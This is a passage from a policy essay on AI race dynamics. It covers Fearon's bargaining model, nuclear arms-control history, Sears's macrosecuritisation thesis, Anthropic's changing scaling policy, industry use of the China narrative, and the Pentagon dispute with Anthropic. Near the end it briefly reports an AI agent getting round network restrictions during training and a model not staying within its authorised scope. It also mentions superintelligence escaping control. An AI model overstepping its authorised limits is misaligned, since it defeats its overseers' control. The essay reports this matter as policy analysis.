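In Fearon's model, a leader whose rivals are catching up is a declining state. Suppose it would win a war 90% of the time today but only 50% of the time after its rival had AGI too. With δ at 0.9 and c at 1, as before, it expects 8 units from attacking now and at most 4.6 from waiting. Its costs of war would probably also be lower now, because its rival is weaker. A president who had justified the race by the danger of a Chinese AGI would find it hard to explain why China should now be allowed to build one.

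A state with overwhelming superiority might not have to fight. It could demand inspections and limits on chips, and its rival might see no point in refusing. How well this works depends on the kind of superiority. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which doesn't. A strategic monopoly might be stable, since nobody could resist it, and this is probably the best argument that primacy could bring peace. Subnuclear dominance looks much less stable. The weaker country would be losing every other kind of contest but could still destroy cities, and it would have good reason to fear losing its deterrent too. A country seeking a strategic monopoly would probably have to pass through this stage first.

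Primacy could also be unstable at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over everyone else in the country. The controller might be one company, the head of a government project or part of the security services. A coup would become much easier, and constitutional government would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A race makes it harder to prepare for this, because the project has to move quickly and in secret, which leaves Congress and the public little chance to decide who should control the system.

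## What the history of nuclear weapons shows

Many critics of the case for primacy also argue from history that efforts to protect humanity as a whole tend to fail when governments treat a dangerous technology as a matter of national survival. Their main evidence is nuclear weapons. American officials understood early that the bomb could lead to catastrophe and seriously considered giving it up, but the two superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

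### The Manhattan Project

The fear that led the United States to build the atomic bomb was reasonable at first. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months the German war office had a secret nuclear project. In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible.

Roosevelt took the warning seriously, but little happened for a long time. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the American programme was stuck in a badly run committee with few resources. The committee's head filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered. The United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three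 years of the programme as in the first three. At its peak, the project employed about one in every thousand Americans.

The United States was far ahead of every other country in developing a nuclear bomb during the Second World War, but it did not learn how far behind Germany was until late in the war. Germany never came close to a bomb. Its scientists seem not to have considered using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would fizzle. Japan's programme had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943.

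Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to Rotblat's later account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. He agreed to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

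Rotblat recalled that many colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. The war against Japan did give the United States a real reason to continue, so momentum alone doesn't explain the decision. But the project had started because of the German threat, and the government did not reconsider when that threat ended. This is a reason to doubt that a government would slow down once it had a safe lead in AI.

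The United States also tried to keep its lead. By the end of the war, it and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The University of Birmingham's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki* identifies fear of an adversary's lasting advantage as a key reason nuclear weapons spread. American scientists had started work because they feared a German monopoly, and the Soviet Union then feared an American one.

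### The plans of 1946

Some American officials tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces this effort from the scientists' early memos through to the United Nations.

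The most detailed American proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, because the materials and equipment for nuclear power could also serve a weapons programme. A UN authority would therefore own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

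One part of the plan could never have worked, because it relied on denaturing nuclear fuel in a way the consultants wrongly believed was possible. The plan's political problems were more serious.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June, made it much tougher. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to guarantee swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything important. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban under which countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would set its own penalties for violations.

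Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal secret information while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm almost at once and then have to trust Soviet law to punish any cheating by the Soviets. This is close to the commitment problem Fearon describes.

News of Soviet spying made the American side harder to persuade. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* explains that President Truman would have had to tell Americans that they were giving up an expensive weapon because Stalin had promised not to build one. By mid-1946 his administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which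 amounted to a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This makes the episode weaker evidence against national securitisation than it first appears. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, so the talks might well have failed even if nobody had spoken of national survival.

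The talks also show how far an appeal on behalf of humanity can get. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history officially offered to give it up, though on terms that favoured itself. Even James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who had been hawkish about the bomb, accepted international control for a time after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets.

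### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes. But the flights were secret, so he could not show the photographs to voters. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength.

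Satellite photographs largely settled the question. In September 1961 American analysts reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States already had more, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American officials announced their country's superiority in October 1961. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for Soviet weakness, so the false belief that the Soviets were ahead may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

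With both the German bomb and the missile gap, Americans feared a rival that was far behind. Both times the United States built weapons on a vast scale, and better information either came too late to change the decision or did not change it. Governments do not always overestimate their enemies, however. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came sooner than most American intelligence officials had expected.

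### Nathan Sears's explanation

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears offered a general explanation for why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone, as they did in 1946. He died in March 2023, soon after completing it, and the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract.

Sears argues that because no world body has the authority and power to act for humanity, the great powers collectively decide whether to act against a shared danger. Within each power, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. If the first group prevails, the great powers may agree to act. If the second does, each power prioritises its own strength, and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger.

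He thinks three things influence which group wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much power domestic groups have over the government and what those groups want, and what leaders believe about the threats. His three detailed case studies are the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

Sears also looked at seven other cases more briefly. Belfield (2023) describes most of the results in *Nathan Sears*. Gideon Futerman's summary of the thesis in *Against Aschenbrenner* adds the ozone hole as at least a partial success. Sears's coding does not include the complications in the table's last column.

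| Issue | Did the great powers agree to act? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Yes | Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea still acquired weapons |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest programme ever |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Industry could develop substitutes fairly cheaply |
| Nuclear winter | Yes | Both superpowers kept thousands of warheads |
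| International control of atomic energy | No | Neither side trusted the other to disarm |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | Nuclear states believe deterrence keeps them safe |
| Global warming, and later the climate emergency | No | Cutting emissions is costly, and industries lobbied against it |
| Biodiversity loss | No | No rival state is an obvious obstacle |
| AI | No | The outcome is still open |

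With the two climate cases counted separately, there are four successes and six failures. Fear of a rival state is a natural explanation for the failure of atomic control, but it seems less important for climate change and biodiversity, where cost and lobbying may explain more. The AI case cannot be independent evidence of how AI will turn out, because Sears had to judge it while it was still unfolding.

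Biological weapons are the hardest case. Belfield, who admired Sears, asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on such a scale. Governments may also have signed it because they had little use for the weapons. President Nixon had already renounced them in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed biological ones. Great powers may find it easy to give up weapons for humanity's sake when they don't much want them. If so, a weapon's military value could explain both why people talk about it in terms of national survival and why governments refuse to give it up, and the talk might make little difference.

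Sears's explanation could still be partly right. Leaders have to judge how valuable a new weapon is, and the arguments they hear at home influence that judgement. A stronger test would compare two technologies of similar military value that officials described in different ways, but such pairs are hard to find.

### How the bomb became hard to remove

Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the article on the triple risk of an AI race, builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026). He asks why states adopted nuclear weapons and why they still have them. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he gives two main reasons.

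The first is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its harms. In 1945 many scientists and some politicians wanted international control, or even a world government, but they could not agree on how serious the threat was. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, alliances, armed forces and military plans depended on the bomb.

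The second reason is that people believe nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, though any that do occur could be far worse. Most of this benefit goes to people alive now, while much of the risk falls on later generations and other countries. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance during a president's four-year term is then about 4%, which may look tolerable if the weapons also prevent conventional wars. Over a century the chance rises to about 63%, but each government could still find the risk during its own term acceptable.

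The public doesn't seem to reason quite so selfishly. Rendall reports surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a distant danger they could do nothing about. Rendall's earlier article, *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), makes a similar point about governments, which keep turning to more pressing concerns.

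This account explains, as rivalry alone does not, why Washington and Moscow both kept large arsenals even though their relations improved greatly after 1989. Calmer rhetoric may therefore not be enough to reverse a decision once a country has come to rely on a weapon.

Rendall is cautious about extending the argument to AI. Many people see superintelligence as a danger to get through once, after which a safe system would remain safe. In that case, the risk would not keep accumulating like the risk of nuclear war. But he doubts that succeeding once would be enough, because alignment may be a long, messy process and may not stay solved. He quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money until somebody reaches the top one, which kills everyone. A company that cares mostly about the near future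 may always want to climb one more rung.

### Applying Sears to AI

Futerman uses Sears's thesis to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", he finds only one that clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Word counts are a crude measure, but these show which danger Aschenbrenner emphasises, although he also warns against losing control of superintelligence.

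Futerman expects national securitisation to make decisions more secretive and sideline cautious scientists, as happened with the atomic bomb. He also doubts that a government that built a lead by treating AI supremacy as a matter of survival could then give up part of that lead for a pause. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat ended, which supports his doubt.

Futerman suggests that a pause may be easier than Aschenbrenner thinks, because superintelligence could be too expensive to build unless a government treats it as an emergency. This is doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do, since it is valuable to ordinary customers. Futerman also argues that a treaty need not take too long, since officials drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year. But the plan failed, so it is weak evidence of how long a successful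 treaty would take.

One reader of the essay objected to its use of Sears. Futerman had written that national securitisation is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to macrosecuritisation failure, and the reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's definition of macrosecuritisation failure includes the lack of "a response by states that is sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger", so failure leaves people in danger by definition. But the definition doesn't establish whether talk of national survival causes that failure, which is a factual question.

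Futerman accepted that he had worded the point poorly. He maintained that Sears's case studies support the causal claim, but he called the definition "quite slippery" and could imagine appeals on behalf of humanity failing while governments still acted effectively. Governments can also agree on a danger and then fail to act effectively. By the quoted definition, the Biological Weapons Convention looks rather like a failure, because the Soviet programme grew after governments had agreed on the danger.

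The same reader, who favoured outreach to national security officials, then asked what the alternative to Aschenbrenner's approach would be if neither a pause nor a successful appeal to humanity was likely. Futerman had already argued that officials could do a lot through ordinary politics, and that Aschenbrenner's approach would put this work at risk. Another reader thought Futerman had shown only that Aschenbrenner ignored other options, not that any would work better. That seems right. Sears's cases give good reason to doubt that an AI emergency focused on China would make anyone safer, but they are not enough to show that an appeal to humanity would succeed.

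Such an appeal also has risks. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Sears had similar doubts. In a message that Belfield quotes, he wondered "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

### Treaties between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union kept signing arms control agreements while each regarded the other as a mortal threat, which is the strongest evidence against a simple version of Sears's thesis. They accepted limits on nuclear tests and on weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and signed the SALT agreements on long-range missiles. The first test ban came in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. By the end of the Cold War, arms control was deeply embedded in the relationship, according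 to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*.

Fear for national security can lead rival states to limit arms as well as race to build them. Belfield suggested to Sears's readers that limits on missile defence were an excellent example of great power cooperation. Such defences might have saved lives in a war, but each side feared that the other's would leave it unable to retaliate. The American and Soviet governments could therefore justify the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on grounds of national security, without having to put humanity first.

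The two governments saw each other the same way in 1972 as in 1946, but their circumstances had changed. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly and would have had to give it up. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side could expect to dominate the other. Satellites also let each count the other's launchers without inspectors on the ground. Both changes suggest that a government's goal matters more than its use of the language of security. A government can accept equal limits if it only wants to avoid being dominated, but not if it seeks primacy.

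These agreements had limits. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so arsenals kept growing for years. Most of the deep cuts came later, as the Cold War was ending. The treaties may have made war less likely, but they did not do what the 1946 plans were meant to do, and both countries lived through several dangerous years before signing them.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

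Ord warns against treating the atomic bomb as a guide to later technologies, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the early nuclear negotiations are only one case. Several differences suggest that agreement on AI would be harder. AI is already valuable throughout the economy, whereas a bomb is useful mainly to armies, so limits on AI would cost companies and their customers more. More countries and companies can develop AI than can develop nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count.

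AI's strategic value may also keep growing. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which further progress adds little. Two countries with 1,000 secure warheads each may feel safe even if one builds 500 more. But if each advance in AI could bring further military gains, neither would know when it had enough. This is the most serious reason to doubt that the treaties of the 1970s are a guide to AI.

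Other differences make agreement look easier. Futerman notes that nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to surrender a monopoly as the United States would have had to in 1946. Neither government can be sure of winning, and both might prefer to keep the present balance. But this advantage would disappear if one country became confident it was about to win.

The danger of losing control of superintelligence could also give rivals a reason to cooperate that they never had with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does not decide by itself to attack the country that built it. If a superintelligence might, even a government that cares only about its own citizens should want neither side to build one too soon. National and human survival would then require much the same restraint, which is close to Belfield's view that existential security is national security.

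Leaders would have to believe in the danger, though, and the history is less encouraging on this point. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the world what an atomic bomb could do, and the war had already made people willing to consider radical proposals, yet in 1946 Truman was still only half persuaded. Zaidi and Dafoe think the dangers of AI are harder to see and may cause no visible disaster before governments have to decide.

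## How the framing affects cooperation between AI companies

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI and make most of the decisions about testing and releasing it. Fear of China can lead a company to promise safeguards only if its competitors adopt them too, keep more of its work secret, take military contracts, or tell legislators that regulation would hand China the lead. But companies also compete with each other for customers and investors, and they might do most of this even if China had no AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies and "is being run against each other".

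### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the safeguards the company would need before it trained or released more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

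Anthropic's original policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this pledge. If a model needed protection against theft that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would stop training equally or more capable models until it could. As a last resort, it would delete the model's weights.

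A footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would be adding little to the total risk in that case. It promised that if it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

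Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made this exception the main structure of the policy. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It still makes some promises about delay, but they depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
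|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor is demonstrably careful | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A close competitor is careless | Pause, or openly lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

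The commitment in the first row applies if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". "Such a model" means a highly capable one, roughly a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

These conditions are about firms. Anthropic refers to "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers", and mentions states in the policy mainly as regulators and possible thieves of model weights. A Chinese company could be the competitor that releases Anthropic from its promise, but so could OpenAI or Google. The change is poor evidence that fear of China weakens safety promises, since commercial competition is enough to explain it.

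Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The argument is reasonable for one company, but if every company used it, none would pause. Each of five similar companies could truthfully say that its own pause would remove only about a fifth of the risk.

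An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the new version wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old policy read as unconditional, which made the move to a conditional one "massive". The footnote supports the employee, but the commenter is right about how most people would have read the policy. In practice, version 2.2 would also have required Anthropic to lower a published standard and explain why in order to carry on in the third situation, while version 3.0 lets it carry on without changing anything.

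Version 3.0 did add some openness. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review some of these reports. The company has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Secrecy

Conditional promises only work if companies can see what their competitors are doing. If Anthropic has three close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, all three will be careful about half the time (51%). But Anthropic has promised to match them only if it has "strong evidence" about every one. If a careful company can prove that it is careful only half the time, Anthropic will have this evidence for all three about 6% of the time.

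Companies that fear Chinese spies have a reason to publish less. Anthropic may redact its risk reports, and it forbids outside reviewers from disclosing proprietary details, such as a model's size and cost, or matters of national security. A company would want to keep most of these details from its American competitors too. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

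Protecting model weights is expensive, even against ordinary criminals. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected this level of security to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees, and that did not include protection against states that targeted the company specifically. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models defend against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. But if Chinese intelligence agencies remained outside, every American company would still have to pay for protection against them, so hostility between the two countries would be costly even if the American companies trusted each other completely.

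### The argument against regulation

A law could solve the problem that Anthropic describes, because no company falls behind by taking precautions that its competitors must also take. Anthropic thinks having outside bodies oversee every frontier developer is probably the best way to achieve its industry-wide recommendations. When a company cites the threat from China to defeat regulation, it also removes one of the easier ways for companies to take precautions together.

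*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, finds that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of its authors wrote in Transformer that the evidence comes mostly from the public record: testimony to Congress, advertisements, policy submissions, defence contracts and campaign spending.

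Since at least 2018, technology executives and investors have argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. That year Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support pro-industry candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global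 AI superiority".

OpenAI (2025) used the argument heavily in its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its submission opened by describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Silicon Republic, *US AI Action Plan*). Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, at least one in every proposal. OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "undermining America's leadership position" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, 2025). OpenAI also wanted the government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and to apply the copyright doctrine of fair use to AI (MLex, *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China*, 2025).

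OpenAI had commercial reasons to want all of these things. A ban would remove a competitor, and a broad reading of fair use would let it train on copyrighted work without paying. It also had a fair complaint about state laws, since a company might sensibly prefer one national rule when legislators had more than 781 AI bills pending. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing a national one, the companies would have no common standard.

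Companies can also argue against regulation without mentioning a rival, so they could still oppose it if the China argument stopped working. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses what witnesses said at the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often treated AI as unstoppable and inferred that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. One said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle".

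The examples in *When the Chips Are Down* show convincingly that companies use the race narrative, but they are much weaker evidence that the narrative changed what governments did. The strongest evidence would be a failed safety law that would have passed without the narrative. At least some powerful legislators have accepted the argument. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI at an event in September 2025, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

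The narrative also doesn't determine what a company asks for. At the same event, Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Each position suits the speaker's company. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found similar disagreements in the companies' submissions for the Action Plan. The companies used the same language of American leadership, but the policies they wanted probably came more from their business interests.

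The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. That patronage is clearest in defence.

### Defence contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024, and all had changed course within a year. The socialist magazine attributes this to the prospect of Pentagon money. That probably explains much of the change, but rivalry with China is one reason the money was available. The Defense Department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as defence companies and officials warned about Chinese ambitions.

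Anthropic took a contract with the Pentagon in 2024 and renewed it in 2025 with two restrictions, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. The military could not use Anthropic's Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on the terms of all the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Pentagon then demanded access to Claude for "any lawful use", and talks collapsed in late February. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting* reports that Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and that Trump gave federal agencies a separate order about the company. Urwin (2026) calls the designation an unprecedented move against an American company.

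The Pentagon had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's terms. It could argue that elected officials and the law, rather than a private contractor, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. But it could have acted on that objection by buying from another company. The designation went much further, stopping Anthropic from working with the government and restricting military contractors from working with Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department’s designation of Anthropic*. Amodei read the designation more narrowly, as covering only the use of Claude within defence contracts. The designation fails the necessity test for emergency measures discussed earlier, because a less harmful step would have given the military what it needed.

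Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*), then ruled against it in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them and had no evidence that the company could sabotage its model. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" was no "blank check" for retaliation (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*).

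The dispute continued after the ruling. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic is fighting a separate designation under another statute. AInauten's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Motion to Lift ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Label* reports that a federal court at one point refused to lift the label. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael insisted that the company was still designated.

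Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating a contract worth $200 million. Anthropic told the courts that the government's actions put "hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue at risk in the near term, so its refusal may have cost it more than the contract. Some other companies considering limits on military use may therefore accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

The case shows that a government can use security powers against a company that limits how its AI is used, even if a judge later finds that the government broke the law. It is weaker evidence about the effects of talk of a race with China, because the dispute was over who controls the military's use of AI. Anthropic had warned about China for years, but this did not protect it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that when companies connect their technology to national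 security, they encourage the government to review and license what they build.

### Where fear of China matters most

Comparing one company's decision to slow down with a joint decision shows how commercial competition differs from rivalry with China. In a hypothetical case, an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses alone, it loses its lead after a month, with or without the Chinese company. If both American companies pause, they have about six months before the Chinese company catches up with the slower of them.

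Fear of China should have little effect on what an American company does alone while its closest competitor is also American, but it limits how long American companies can slow down together. It also determines whether they use those six months at all, because leaders who think a Chinese lead would end their country's freedom will not want to come close to losing their own lead. A safety law that slowed every American company would face the same limit, which may be why the China argument comes up so often in debates about regulation. The argument is strongest when companies or legislators are trying to solve the problem of domestic competition.

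### Attempts to slow down together

Amodei tried to get past that problem in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which he published on 12 September 2026, two months after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right".

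Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can be careful without an agreement. But a company that is willing to delay one product for a few weeks may not be willing to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it.

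Amodei still wanted the democracies to have a large lead over China so that they would have time to spare. In the example above, chip controls might widen the gap with China from seven months to twelve, and the American companies could then agree to spend some of the extra time on safety. His position is therefore consistent, provided the companies reach such an agreement.

The Internet Governance Project had criticised Anthropic's policies in August, before the essay appeared. It argued that global governance of AI would need China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of theft. "It's hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance", it concluded. That is too strong, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the decades in which the two countries signed arms control treaties. But chip controls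 may well make China less willing to join Amodei's third step, which requires its help.

The first step may matter more than it looks, because evaluators inside a company can supply the evidence that conditional promises require. In the earlier example, three careful competitors could rarely all prove it. If evaluators raised each one's chance of proving it from 50% to 90%, the chance that Anthropic had evidence about all three would rise from about 6% to 37%. The evaluators would need enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. Companies can give them this access without agreeing on a pace or trusting a competitor to slow down.

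In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right about how slow they are, voluntary steps by companies will have to come first. But the companies have been much quicker to agree on evaluators than on the pace of development. By early October, six technology companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, but the companies had not announced any common limit on pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

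After an agent got round network restrictions during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Ferguson (2026) had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June that the only constraints on the AI races were financial and physical. OpenAI's pause is an exception, and the company made it while politicians in both parties were still talking about beating China. But OpenAI was responding to problems with its own systems rather than to an agreement with anyone, and its competitors were free to carry on.

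## How the framing affects agreement between governments

Congress can pass a law that slows every American AI company at once, but only an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could slow Chinese companies too. Fear of China therefore matters both when Congress debates rules at home and when officials from the two countries negotiate.

### The regulation sacrifice

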